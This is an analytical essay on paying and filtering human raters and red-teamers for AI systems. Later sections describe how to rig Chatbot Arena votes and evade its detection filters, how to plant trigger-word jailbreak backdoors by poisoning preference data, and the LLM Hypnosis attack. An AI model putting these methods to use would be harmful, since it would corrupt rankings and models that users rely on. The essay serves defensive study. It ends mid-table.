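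When valid reports are the problem, a fix is the most useful work a programme can request. One form of proof that Google has accepted is a repair the software's maintainers have already adopted. Reviewing a repair usually takes a maintainer less time than writing one. A fix should not be compulsory, though, because many people who can find a flaw don't know the software well enough to repair it.

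AI developers can ask for similar proof from people who attack their models. If a contributor says that a prompt makes a model give dangerous instructions, the developer can run the prompt again. One attempt isn't enough, because a model's answers vary. A prompt that works 30% of the time will fail three times in a row about 34% of the time, but ten times in a row only about 3% of the time. Ten attempts take little compute and would expose most invented transcripts. A contributor can still exaggerate the danger just as easily, so someone has to judge whether the answers are actually dangerous.

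## Ratings and preferences with no correct answer to check

A developer can rerun a reported prompt to see whether it works, but has no such test for a rater's preference between two answers. Deposits and track records both require the developer to judge each submission right or wrong. If 60% of careful raters prefer answer A and 40% prefer B, a developer that treats A as correct will take money or points from the 40% who chose B.

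In many comparisons, one answer is plainly better, and nearly everyone who reads both will choose it. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, accept this for clear differences in quality but worry more about value judgements, such as whether an answer is harmful or politically neutral. People may disagree about these, understand a word like "helpful" differently, or have no opinion and answer only because somebody asked.

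Careless raters are also harder to detect when careful raters often disagree. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models a rater who considers some comparisons properly and picks at random on the rest. Suppose an expert checks the rater's answers, and careful people, including the expert, split 90 to 10 on every comparison. A fully careful rater will agree with the expert 82% of the time, and someone who always picks at random will agree 50% of the time, so about 20 checks are usually enough to tell them apart. If careful people split 60 to 40, the careful rater will agree with the expert only 52% of the time, and telling the two apart will take nearly 7,000 checks.

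Real data contains both easy and hard comparisons. In three of the four datasets that Liu, Wang and colleagues examined, even an ideal expert would need 100 to 500 checks per rater to distinguish fully careful raters from somewhat less careful ones. They point out that a developer who could afford this could pay the experts to do the rating instead, but would then need a way to assess the experts.

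### Gold questions and bonuses

Gold questions avoid most of this difficulty because the developer can choose comparisons on which almost everyone agrees. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) studies how to combine them with bonus pay. In its model, raters choose how careful to be, and more care takes more effort. The developer can't observe how careful they are, so it pays a bonus if their answers to the gold questions are good enough.

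Raters who know the rule will adjust to it. Suppose a job has 100 comparisons, 20 of which are gold. Reading a comparison properly takes two minutes, guessing takes five seconds, and the rater could earn $15 an hour elsewhere. A rater who reads a gold question gets it right 95% of the time.

| | Reads all 100 | Reads 80, guesses 20 | Guesses all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gold questions right | 19 | 17.2 | 10 |
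| Value of time spent | $50.00 | $40.42 | $2.08 |
| Gain if 16 right answers earn $55 | $4.86 | $7.02 | −$1.76 |
| Gain if each right answer beyond ten earns $6, with a minimum of 14 right | $4.00 | $2.54 | −$0.53 |

The $55 bonus prevents random clicking, but it also makes skipping a fifth of the work more profitable than doing all of it, because a careful rater is so likely to pass that she can do less and still probably pass. Paying for each right answer removes this incentive and costs the developer about the same.

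Theory supports the same conclusion. Liu, Wang and colleagues compare each payment scheme with an ideal one in which the developer can see how careful everyone is. With n test questions, the developer's loss relative to this ideal shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) under a single bonus and 1/n under pay that rises steadily with the score. If these long-run rates already apply at 25 questions, going from 25 to 100 would reduce the loss by a factor of about 2.4 with the bonus and 4 with the rising pay.

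Gold questions must have clear answers and must look like the other questions in the job. To find them, Liu, Cai and colleagues use a reward model to estimate what share of people would prefer each answer, and choose the comparisons where that share is furthest from 50%. Human experts can then review the selection. On most of the six datasets they tried, the model's predictions for the most lopsided tenth of comparisons matched the human labels more than 90% of the time.

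They tested the disguised gold questions against obvious checks, such as "Please select the first option", on 90 raters recruited through Prolific. For each type of check, they compared the accuracy on ordinary comparisons of raters who passed every check with that of raters who failed at least one. The gap was larger with the disguised gold questions, so these were better at identifying careful raters. The study doesn't measure how much extra care a bonus would produce.

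A developer shouldn't demand a perfect score, because a rater who gets each gold question right 95% of the time has a 64% chance of missing at least one out of 20. Gold questions are also weak evidence of how someone handles contested comparisons, because the developer has deliberately left those out. A chatbot would probably pass too, since it can recognise an obviously better answer as easily as it can pass the attention checks in Westwood's study.

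### Asking the same person twice

Another way to handle disagreement among raters is to compare each rater's answers with her own earlier ones, so it doesn't matter whether anyone else shares her opinion. Liu, Wang and colleagues propose including some comparisons twice. If a careful rater repeats her choice 95% of the time and a random clicker 50% of the time, a rule requiring at least eight matches out of ten will pass 99% of careful raters and about 5% of random clickers.

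The weakness is that people can be consistent without being careful. Someone who always picks the first answer will make the same choice each time unless the developer swaps the order, and someone who always picks the longer answer will do so even if the order is swapped. Ghafouri and colleagues add that two people can each be perfectly consistent while answering different questions, if one takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and the other takes it to mean "supportive".

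Removing inconsistent raters can also change the results a great deal. When Ghafouri and colleagues did this, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. The inconsistent ratings leaned in one direction, so they hadn't cancelled out.

Some of those raters may have had no real opinion, in which case removing them is an improvement. Others may have had a weak preference, like a person who chooses A three times out of four, and Ghafouri and colleagues think such answers are still useful. Giving these answers less weight is safer than discarding them, and much safer than fining the people who gave them.

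### Paying raters to agree

Peer prediction tries to reward honesty when nobody can check the truth, by basing a rater's pay on how her answers compare with other people's. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, reviews more than 25 such methods. The simplest pays two people when their answers match. In Lehmann's example, a player labelling a picture recognises an Iberian lynx. She is more likely to be paid if she writes just "lynx", because her partner probably won't know the species.

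Suppose two raters see the same two answers and each earns $1 if their choices match. The two answers are equally likely to be better, a careful rater identifies the better one 80% of the time, and reading them takes 10 cents' worth of effort. The table shows one rater's average gain.

| | Other rater reads and is honest | Other rater always picks the first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reads and is honest | 58 cents | 40 cents |
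| Always picks the first answer | 50 cents | $1 |

If both raters are honest, neither can gain by changing alone, which economists call an equilibrium. But always picking the first answer is also an equilibrium, and it pays 42 cents more while giving the developer no information. A rater who is unsure about the others should be honest only if she thinks at least 88% of them are. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) describes the same kind of instability, in which people who keep adjusting to each other under this payment rule drift towards an uninformative consensus.

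Lehmann describes a 2014 experiment by Gao and colleagues in which online workers played a simple peer prediction game over many rounds. The workers quickly learned to coordinate on false reports that paid more than true ones, while workers on fixed pay were more honest. However, the game made coordination unusually easy and reporting the truth took no effort, which favoured fixed pay.

A more elaborate payment rule can make laziness less profitable. In *Carrot and Stick*, Chen, Feng and Yu (2024) designed such a rule for preference comparisons. Three raters each answer a yes-or-no question. The first says whether A is better than B, the second whether C is better than B, and the third whether C is better than A. The first rater earns $2 if her answer matches the second rater's but not the third's, loses $2 if it matches the third's but not the second's, and otherwise gets nothing.

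Suppose all three raters would rank the answers in the same order, and the first prefers A to B. The order must be ABC, ACB or CAB. If it is ABC or CAB, the other two raters give matching replies, so the first gets nothing. If it is ACB, the second says yes and the third says no, so an honest yes earns the first rater $2 and a false no costs her $2. If the three orders are equally likely, honesty earns her 67 cents on average.

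If all raters always say yes, none of them earns anything. But a rater who expects the others to say yes gains nothing by reading, so saying yes without reading is still an equilibrium. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) notes that peer prediction always has uninformative equilibria, and that they usually take less effort than honest ones.

Chen and colleagues also assume that a rater's own opinion is her best guide to what others think. Someone who knows her tastes are unusual would earn more by reporting what most people like. Under simple matching, a rater who prefers B when 60% of people prefer A earns 40 cents by answering honestly and 60 cents by saying A.

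The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, is better for some minorities. Each person gives an answer and predicts how others will answer, and answers score well if they are more common than the group predicted. If 40% choose B over A but the group predicted only 30%, B scores log(40/30), or 0.29, and A scores log(60/70), or −0.15. The rule therefore penalises a minority if the group overestimates its size. It also needs a large group, and it has dishonest equilibria in which people score at least as well as in the honest one.

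Lehmann concludes that the evidence is too weak to recommend any of these methods yet, partly because few people understand them. Most experiments on the truth serum have simply told people that honesty would maximise their pay, without explaining why. This works surprisingly well. In one study, people donating real money gave 44% of their earnings, while people answering hypothetically said they would give 77%. Those who answered hypothetically but believed that the scoring rewarded honesty said 47%. However, honesty doesn't always maximise pay, and people who rate for a living may find that out.

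### Staked ratings

Some designs add a stake that raters can lose. In *TRUST*, Huang, Tan and colleagues (2026) propose a network in which auditors stake cryptocurrency and vote on whether pieces of AI reasoning are sound. Auditors submit their votes in coded form and reveal them later, so they can't copy each other. A vote counts as correct if it agrees with the consensus. Correct votes earn 6 units, and incorrect votes have a 20% to 50% chance of costing 8 units, depending on the auditor's reputation.

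This is reasonable when there is a fact to discover. An honest auditor who is wrong 30% of the time still earns at least 3 units per vote on average. But Huang and colleagues also want to use the network to collect preference comparisons, with three to five people labelling each one. Their quality score for these labels combines agreement with other raters, gold questions, consistency and expertise, and raters with low scores can lose their stakes.

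The next table shows what would happen if preference raters faced the auditors' rewards and penalties and a simple majority decided what was correct. It assumes that 60% of people prefer A on every comparison, the other raters are honest, and each rater's reputation has settled at its long-run average.

| | Average gain per vote, panel of 5 | Average gain per vote, panel of 101 |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers A and says so | 4.6 | 5.9 |
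| Prefers B and says so | 1.8 | −3.7 |
| Prefers B but says A | 4.6 | 5.9 |

With five raters, supporters of B are often in the majority by luck, so they still profit from voting honestly, though less than they would by conforming. With 101 raters, they are almost always in the minority and lose money. Larger panels make a vote more accurate when there is a correct answer, but here they make honest minority raters more likely to lose money. A rater who prefers B has to conform, lose money or leave, and in each case the developer will underestimate support for B.

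Hiding the votes doesn't solve this, because a rater can guess the majority's opinion without seeing it. TRUST also gives people with larger stakes more weight in the audit votes and a better chance of being selected. For preference data, that would mean counting rich people's tastes more than poor people's.

### Estimating care without a charge

A developer can also leave entry free and decide later how much to trust each person. ChatGPT sometimes shows users two answers and asks which they prefer. OpenAI can't add gold questions here, because users write their own prompts. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, suggest generating the two answers with different models, one known to be better. Attentive users should choose the better model's answers more often than careless users.

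If μ is the share of comparisons on which fully attentive people prefer the stronger model, and η is a user's attentiveness from 0 to 1, the user will choose the stronger model with probability

1/2 + η(μ − 1/2)

Suppose μ is 74%. Over 50 comparisons, a fully attentive user will choose the stronger model about 37 times and a random clicker about 25 times. Keeping only users who choose it at least 31 times would exclude about 2% of the attentive users and admit about 6% of the random clickers. With only ten comparisons per user, the two groups would overlap far more.

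Cai and Li tested the method on 400 simulated users, each with 50 comparisons. They kept the 80% who seemed most attentive and trained a model on their choices. In four tests, filtering raised the trained model's win rate against the original by between 1 and 6 percentage points, for example from 63% to 67%. Filtering didn't help when both answers came from the same model, because attentive and careless users then looked alike.

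Every attentive user in the simulation had the same preferences, which came from a reward model, but real users' preferences differ. Someone who likes short, plain answers might consistently prefer the weaker model. This method would classify that person as careless even if they read everything, because the formula doesn't account for attentive users who disagree.

Even so, filtering afterwards has a big advantage over charging people to take part, which means some ratings are never sent. With a filter, the developer still has the discarded ratings, so it can try a different cutoff or check whether the filter removes one group more than another.

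### Who stops responding

A participation cost can distort the results even if every remaining rating is careful and honest. Suppose 600 of a model's 1,000 users prefer style A and 400 prefer style B. If the developer introduces a cost and only 5% of the first group and 20% of the second still respond, the remaining raters will be 30 people who prefer A and 80 who prefer B.

| | Prefer A | Prefer B | Share preferring A |
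|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 600 | 400 | 60% |
| Respondents | 30 | 80 | 27% |

A reward model trained on these 110 responses would predict that people prefer B by a wide margin, and the developer would then train its model towards a style that most users like less. This could happen without any careless or hostile contributors, because people who prefer B are unhappy with the current model and feel more strongly about it.

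Survey researchers often correct for uneven response by giving more weight to underrepresented groups. Here, counting each A response 20 times and each B response five times would restore the 600 and 400. But the developer can't choose those weights without knowing how many users prefer A, which is what it was trying to find out.

In practice, it would have to use something it already knows about its users, such as age. This works if age explains why some people respond and others don't. Suppose instead that response rates still depend only on which style people prefer, and that 80% of 500 younger users and 40% of 500 older users prefer A.

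| | Users preferring A | Respondents preferring A | Respondents preferring B | Share of respondents preferring A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | 400 of 500 | 20 | 20 | 50% |
| Older | 200 of 500 | 10 | 60 | 14% |

Giving the two age groups equal weight raises the estimate for A from 27% to 32%, still far below the true 60%. If younger and older users had the same preferences, reweighting by age wouldn't help.

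Reweighting also makes the estimates less precise. Suppose the developer did know a characteristic that perfectly explained the response rates, and used weights of 20 and 5. On a question unrelated to that characteristic, its 110 responses would be only about as informative as 71 equally weighted ones.

A better remedy is to waive the cost for a random sample of users and encourage them all to answer. If 100 people answered, the estimate for A would usually fall between 50% and 70%, which is imprecise but enough to show that 27% is badly wrong. The sample has to be random because a general invitation would again attract the people who care most.

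### Earning the right to write

Community Notes, on the social network X, is a large system that scores contributors' track records without correct answers to check their ratings against. Volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate whether the notes are helpful. In 2022 Twitter, as X was then called, made new contributors start with a Rating Impact score of zero. The score rises when their ratings match a note's eventual status and falls when they don't. Contributors can start writing notes when they reach five points.

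According to *Auditing the Auditors* (2026), writers also lose this right when at least three of their five latest notes end up labelled "Not Helpful". The paper warns that both rules may push people to rate and write what they expect others to approve of, much as payments for agreement do.

Community Notes partly guards against this through its rule for deciding which notes are helpful. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) explains that a note needs support from people with sufficiently different views, not just a simple majority, so that raters' political leanings don't predict their ratings. A contributor therefore can't reliably score well by siding with the larger political camp, but someone who sincerely values notes that only one camp likes still loses points.

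BGR's *Twitter's Community Notes Feature Is Getting More Restrictive* quotes Community Notes as saying that the rating requirement had raised average note quality so much that it would now apply to existing contributors too. The announcement gave no figures. Average quality can rise while the number of good notes falls, and the number of good edits did fall on the wikis that began requiring accounts.

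Later research suggests that a shortage of ratings is a bigger problem than bad ratings. *The Laziness of the Crowd* (2026) examined 1,816 posts with notes and found that notes on harder-to-check claims were nearly as long as other notes and had almost as many links. They failed mainly because fewer people rated them. Effort therefore affects which questions people answer as well as who answers them. The share of notes that earn "helpful" status has also broadly declined since May 2024, so most writers see most of their notes go unpublished.

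AI programs can now also write notes, but people still decide which ones X displays. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) reports that most AI-written notes that people found helpful were on posts where no human had proposed a note. Volunteers' time for rating is now the main constraint. Requiring people to rate notes before they can write them does increase the time spent rating, but only until they reach five points.

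## Attackers who can afford the cost

Careless raters mostly add noise, while an attacker's ratings all push in the same direction. Suppose 5,100 honest people prefer answer A and 4,900 prefer answer B. If another 1,000 people click at random, about half will choose each answer and A will almost certainly stay ahead, but an attacker can make B win with only 201 votes.

Attackers also have a different reason to pay. Unlike a speculator, an attacker may gain nothing from any single contribution but a lot once enough of them have changed the result. Acceptance is only a means to that end, and the participation cost is one more item in the budget. If an attack needs n accepted contributions that cost c each, and success is worth V to the attacker, the cost deters the attack only if

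nc > V

Suppose a company would gain $5,000 if a chatbot recommended its product, and it would take 100 ratings to make that happen. A $25 fee per rating would add up to $2,500, so the attack would still be profitable. The fee would have to be more than $50 per rating to make the attack lose money.

A deposit is even less of an obstacle than a fee, because the refund that makes deposits fairer to experts also goes to attackers whose work looks honest. If the developer accepts 95% of the company's ratings, the company must submit about 105 to get 100 accepted. A $25 fee per rating would cost the company $2,632 in total, but a $25 deposit per rating would cost only $132 because the company gets the rest back.

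### Rigging a leaderboard

Some of the best estimates of n come from Chatbot Arena (now LMArena), a website that ranks language models by public vote. Visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site scores each model using the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that people prefer model A to model B is 1/(1 + e^(b − a)), where a and b are the models' scores. A high rank brings publicity and can influence customers and investors.

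In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) showed that software could recognise a chosen model's answers more than 95% of the time, even though the voting site hides model names. They then took 1,670,250 real votes by 477,322 users and simulated adding votes from an attacker who votes only when the target model appears. Moving a model from second place to first took 696 votes, and from fifth to first took 3,127. At the bottom of the table, where models have fewer votes, moving from 129th to 125th took 381.

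The simulation left out the site's defences, such as bot detection. Members of the Chatbot Arena team worked on the study and said they knew of no real attempts to manipulate the rankings.

This table shows what the 3,127 votes would cost at three prices, and what everyone else would have paid if all the original votes were honest.

| Charge per vote | Attacker (3,127 votes) | All honest voters (1,670,250 votes) | Average honest voter (3.5 votes) |
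|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | $313 | $167,025 | $0.35 |
| $1 | $3,127 | $1.67 million | $3.50 |
| $25 | $78,175 | $41.8 million | $87 |

Whatever the charge per vote, honest voters together pay 534 times as much as the attacker. If first place were worth $100,000 to a developer, deterring the attack would require a charge of about $32 a vote, and honest voters would have to pay about $53 million in total. Most of them would presumably stop voting instead.

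Charging for each prompt looks more promising. The target model rarely appears, so the attacker had to submit about 206,000 prompts to cast those 3,127 votes. At 10 cents a prompt, the attack would cost $20,600, compared with $313 at 10 cents a vote. If honest visitors voted after every prompt, together they would pay only about eight times as much as the attacker.

However, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) found in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* that an attacker can also use prompts that don't bring up the target model. The site calculates all the scores together, so a vote between two other models can change the target's rank, for instance by lowering a rival's score. In one simulation, an attacker who cast 20,000 votes on whichever models appeared raised the target by about ten places on average. Using only the comparisons that involved the target raised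 it by about four. An attacker who votes on every comparison wastes no prompts, so a charge per prompt costs him no more than a charge per vote.

Both teams tested defences, with mixed results. Min and colleagues tried suspending people who gave the same response many times in a row. This removed 80% of the gain from an attack that abstained whenever the target was absent, but an attacker can avoid the rule by voting at random instead. They also tried a statistical test for unusual voting patterns. An attacker who mixed in about 20% normal votes reduced the test's detection rate to 20% and lost less than 15% of the gain. Finally, they discarded votes that contradicted the expected result, but even the strictest version of this filter let the target rise by six or seven places.

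Huang, Nasr and colleagues found that attackers could also evade detection by following the public rankings when they voted on other models. The site could catch these attackers by publishing slightly inaccurate scores, but this would mislead honest readers too.

*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann et al., 2026) describes an attack that is even harder to filter because every vote can be honest. The attacker writes prompts on subjects where the target model does well, then votes for the better answer. In a simulation based on about 100,000 Arena votes, adding as many as 10,000 votes on Hungarian prompts moved one model from 33rd place to 18th. The attacker could pass gold questions, keep a good track record and recover every deposit. Fleisig and colleagues suggest grouping similar prompts and giving each group equal weight, so that adding many prompts in one language has less effect.

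Some rankings are so close that a handful of votes decides them. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, searched for the most influential votes and found that removing two of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes changed the top model. In both votes, a leading model had lost to one ranked below 40th. MT-bench, which uses expert judges and 80 carefully designed questions, was much more stable. Changing its top model required removing 92 of 3,355 votes. An outsider can't delete other people's votes, but a filter that wrongly rejected two honest ones could change the winner.

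### Poisoning a model through its feedback

When a developer trains a model on ratings, an attacker can try to change the model itself. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) gives an early estimate of how many ratings this takes. Rando and Tramèr used about 42,500 published comparisons in which people had chosen the less harmful of two answers. In some of them, they added a secret trigger word to the prompt and reversed the choice. They wanted the trained model to comply with harmful requests when a prompt contained the word and to behave normally otherwise.

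Poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons (212) reduced the reward model's accuracy on prompts with the trigger from 73% to about 43%. But the final model learned the behaviour only when about 5% of them (roughly 2,100) were poisoned. An attack limited to one harmful topic needed about 3%.

At $1 per comparison, 2,100 comparisons would cost only $2,100. Supplying one in every twenty comparisons would be harder, and Rando and Tramèr thought it might be impractical. They also assumed that the developer didn't check the labels. But the reward model remained accurate on ordinary prompts, so standard tests wouldn't have revealed the attack. Gold questions probably wouldn't either, since the attacker can honestly answer any question that doesn't contain the trigger.

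Later attacks needed less poisoned data. *SAFER* (2025) cites one that worked with 0.5% when the developer trained the model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. Another succeeded by reversing 0.3% of the labels, which would be about 130 in Rando and Tramèr's dataset. But that attacker chose which labels to reverse, which an outside rater usually can't do with other people's ratings. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites a theoretical analysis which found that an attacker who can only add new comparisons may need many of them.

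*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who, like an ordinary user, can only write prompts and rate the answers. The attacker prompts the model so that it sometimes produces a false statement, and gives a positive rating when it does. Hillel and colleagues simulated this by training small open models on a mixture of poisoned and ordinary ratings.

With 100 poisoned ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones, a model chose false financial news in 73% of multiple-choice questions, compared with 34% without them. Those 100 ratings would cost $10 at 10 cents each, $100 at $1 and $2,500 at $25. Even the highest price might not deter someone who stood to profit from a false story about the stock market.

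The attack was much weaker when the model had to write its own answers. False claims rarely appeared until half of 10,000 ratings were poisoned, and even then they appeared in only 16% of answers. Insecure code was an exception. With 200 poisoned ratings out of 2,000, the model wrote code with a particular security flaw in 60% of its programming answers. Hillel and colleagues suggest it is easier to make a model favour something it can already do than to teach it a new fact. They tested no defences, and commercial systems may have some that would stop the attack.

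These studies disagree about whether honest ratings can dilute an attack. Rando and Tramèr thought the poisoned share mattered more than the number of poisoned examples seen in training, because their attack worked less well with two rounds of training on 3% poisoned data than with one round on 5%. Hillel and colleagues tested this more directly by varying the number of ordinary ratings, and found that the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned ones.

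In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in ordinary training text. They trained models of several sizes to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough and 100 were not, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data when they fine-tuned existing models to comply with harmful requests.

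The attacker in these experiments could write whole documents, whereas a rater can only choose among answers the model has produced. Still, the results suggest that a developer shouldn't rely on the size of its dataset for protection. Collecting more honest data after an attack may help somewhat, since further training on clean text gradually weakened the attack's effect in one experiment.

### Driving away the honest majority

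On leaderboards, honest votes dilute an attack. Fleisig and colleagues repeated their simulations with datasets between a quarter and twice the original size, and found that the number of manipulated votes needed grew roughly in proportion to the total. LMArena's main text leaderboard now has more than five million votes. If the same relationship holds there, an attacker would need about 9,400 votes instead of the 3,127 in the earlier example.

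Min and colleagues added 100,000 honest votes to about 1.5 million existing ones, which reduced the attacker's gain by only about one place. This seems to show less dilution, but the number of votes grew by less than 7%, so a large effect would have been surprising.

If honest votes protect a ranking, a fee that drives honest voters away makes the ranking easier to manipulate. Suppose each vote costs an attacker 10 cents in time and computing, and the number of votes the attacker needs falls in proportion to honest participation.

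| Fee per vote | Honest votes that remain | Votes the attacker needs | Total cost of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 3,127 | $313 |
| $1 | 50% | 1,564 | $1,720 |
| $1 | 10% | 313 | $344 |
| $1 | 5% | 156 | $172 |

A $1 fee makes the attack cheaper if it drives away more than about 91% of honest votes. That could easily happen on a site where people vote for free out of curiosity. In the Kenyan bed net trial, a 75-cent price deterred three quarters of the women who would have taken a free net, and a net is worth far more to its owner than a vote on a chatbot is to a voter.

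Keeping old votes would protect a leaderboard for a while. New models would become vulnerable first, because they have no old votes to dilute an attack.

This problem is smaller if an attack's success depends more on the number of poisoned ratings than on their share, as Hillel and colleagues found. Losing honest ratings would then hardly change how many poisoned ratings an attacker needs, but only because the honest ratings offered little protection to begin with.

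### One person with many accounts

An attacker who needs 3,127 votes can spread them over many accounts so that no single account looks suspicious. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) studied this problem in computer networks that have no central operator. These networks guard against faulty or hostile members by relying on several members at once, which fails if one person controls them all under different names.

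Douceur showed that without a central authority to vouch for identities, Sybil attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions, such as everyone having similar resources. If joining requires a payment or a computing puzzle, someone with 100 times the resources of an ordinary member can join 100 times. Everyone would also have to solve the puzzle at the same time, or one computer could solve it again later for another identity. Unequal resources also helped defeat email puzzles, since spammers could use hijacked computers.

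A charge per account works differently from a charge per item. Huang, Nasr and colleagues express the total cost of an attack as

(N / m) × cost per account + N × cost per action + setup cost

where N is the number of actions the attack needs, m is the number allowed per account, and N/m is rounded up. An action can be a prompt or a vote. They put the setup cost, for software that recognises the target model, at $440.

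Suppose an account costs the attacker $5. If its use is unlimited, one account is enough for all 206,000 prompts, so the account charge adds only $5. A limit of 100 prompts per account raises the number of accounts needed to 2,060 and the total charge to $10,300.

A fee of 5 cents per prompt would also cost the attacker $10,300, but honest users would pay at least $83,500. An account requirement could cost most honest users almost nothing, because each needs only one account while the attacker needs thousands. Huang, Nasr and colleagues point out that honest people usually already have an email address, a phone number or a social media profile to sign in with.

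Some charges per action can also fall mainly on attackers. Huang, Nasr and colleagues estimate that if the site ignored prompts that people had used before, an attacker would spend about $2.20 preparing each new prompt, or about $450,000 for the whole attack. Honest visitors mostly write their own prompts anyway. However, Min and colleagues built software that also recognised models from their answers to unfamiliar prompts, so an attacker may be able to avoid this cost.

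### Limiting each person's influence

A limit per account can also protect training data. The table covers an attack like the one in *LLM Hypnosis*, with 100 poisoned ratings and 10,000 honest ones, each from a different person. It assumes that an account costs the attacker $5, that honest users already have one, and that the attacker could hire real people for $20 each.

| Measure | Attacker's cost | Honest raters' total cost |
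|---|---|---|
| $1 fee per rating | $100 | $10,000 |
| $5 fee per rating | $500 | $50,000 |
| Account required, no limit | $5 | Almost nothing |
| Account required, 10 ratings each | $50 | Almost nothing |
| Account required, one rating each | $500 | Almost nothing |
| Proof of being a distinct person, one rating each | $2,000 | One identity check per person |

A limit of one rating per account deters the attacker as much as a $5 fee does, without charging anyone else. But applying that limit to everything a person rates would waste a lot of useful feedback. A developer could instead limit how many of a person's ratings count on the same subject, though attackers would try to make related ratings look like they are about separate subjects.

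The last row requires a way to stop people from registering twice. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* describes certification by a trusted authority as the only approach that could eliminate Sybil attacks. The authority would have to give each person exactly one identity and cancel any that were lost or stolen. In practice, checking that people are distinct takes manual or in-person work, which is expensive for a large system.

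Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, propose a way to limit each person's participation while protecting their privacy. An issuer, such as a government, would give each person one digital credential. The holder could then prove to a website that they were a real person without revealing which one. The website could recognise returning holders and so enforce a limit, but it couldn't link their activity to what they did elsewhere. HackerOne's identity check also allows each person only one profile, but people must show their documents to a verification company.

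A credential doesn't prove that its holder is honest, since people could sell their ratings or let someone else use their credential. Huang, Nasr and colleagues concede that a site can't reliably stop an attacker who hires many real users. But requiring credentials changes the price of an attack, which then depends on how many people the attacker must recruit and what they charge. Recruiting 100 people is also harder to keep secret than opening 100 accounts. However, the requirement would exclude anyone who couldn't get a credential from giving feedback, including people whose documents the issuer didn't accept.

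A developer can also reduce the influence of extreme ratings by using the median, the middle of the ranked scores, instead of the average. Suppose ten people score an answer out of 10, and one of them thinks it deserves a 4 while the others give it at least a 5. If that person gives it a 0 instead, the average falls by 0.4 points but the median doesn't change. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) explains that the median is "strategy-proof" in this situation, meaning that nobody can bring the result closer to their true opinion by lying.

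Using the median doesn't help much with the attacks described above. When raters choose between two answers, they have no score to exaggerate. The median is also the same whether 100 scores come from 100 people or from one person with 100 accounts.

Combining raters' feedback with a median rule may not make individual raters honest. *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2024) models raters who each want the system to adopt their own answer. Under this rule, they all report the same value to improve their chances, whatever they think.

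Making a system fully strategy-proof can also hurt honest people. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves that with k raters, any strategy-proof method can in the worst case achieve as little as 1/k of the greatest possible total benefit to them. The paper proposes a median-based method that is not fully strategy-proof, but gives each rater less to gain from lying as the amount of data grows.

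Another option is to remove the comparisons that could do the most damage. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) calculates how much reversing each comparison would affect training, then discards or downweights those with the largest effect. The developer doesn't need to know which comparisons an attacker has changed. Discarding works best when the attacker has concentrated on the most influential comparisons, but it also removes honest answers to them, which may be the most useful for training.

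## Open and selected entry in AI red teaming

AI developers ask red-teamers to attack their models and report how they got past the safeguards. The developers want to attract skilled attackers without helping anyone build a weapon. Their programmes range from contests that anyone can enter to ones that admit people by invitation only, and none appears to charge an entry fee.

### What each programme asks of applicants

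Contests are the easiest red-teaming programs to enter. Gray Swan, a company that tests models for AI developers, runs a website called the Arena, where people compete for prizes by trying to make models break their rules. It relaunched the site in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes, its largest pool so far, sponsored by Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI, according to *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026). Before the relaunch, Gray Swan's rules admitted anyone over 18 outside five barred countries, limited each person to one account and banned automated tools. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) ran a $100,000 contest and stated that entry required no purchase.

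Open bounties accept reports from the public all year, but mostly exclude jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to produce answers its safeguards should block. OpenAI (2026) launched a public Safety Bug Bounty in March for problems such as an AI agent that leaks a user's data after reading text an attacker planted. The attack has to work at least half the time, which OpenAI can check by repeating it. Google's AI programme pays up to $30,000 for security flaws but doesn't cover problems with the content of a model's output, according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*. Anthropic's public security bounty also excludes jailbreaks, although people can report them by email.

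Anyone who wants to be paid for a jailbreak usually has to apply. OpenAI (2026) turned its biology bounty into a permanent private programme in July and doubled the top reward to $50,000. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and those accepted sign a confidentiality agreement. In an earlier round, the *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (OpenAI, 2026), the agreement covered every prompt, answer, finding and message. OpenAI also invited people from a list of trusted biology red-teamers.

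Anthropic calls its jailbreak bounties invitation-only, but people can apply for an invitation. In *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025), the company offered up to $25,000 for jailbreaks of an unreleased system and said it was limiting entry so that it could give testers timely feedback. Concern about reviewers' time also led software projects to consider fees. Microsoft recruits outside testers through universities and regional experts, according to Siva Kumar's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (2026).

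| Programme | Entry | Main condition | Top reward |
|---|---|---|---|
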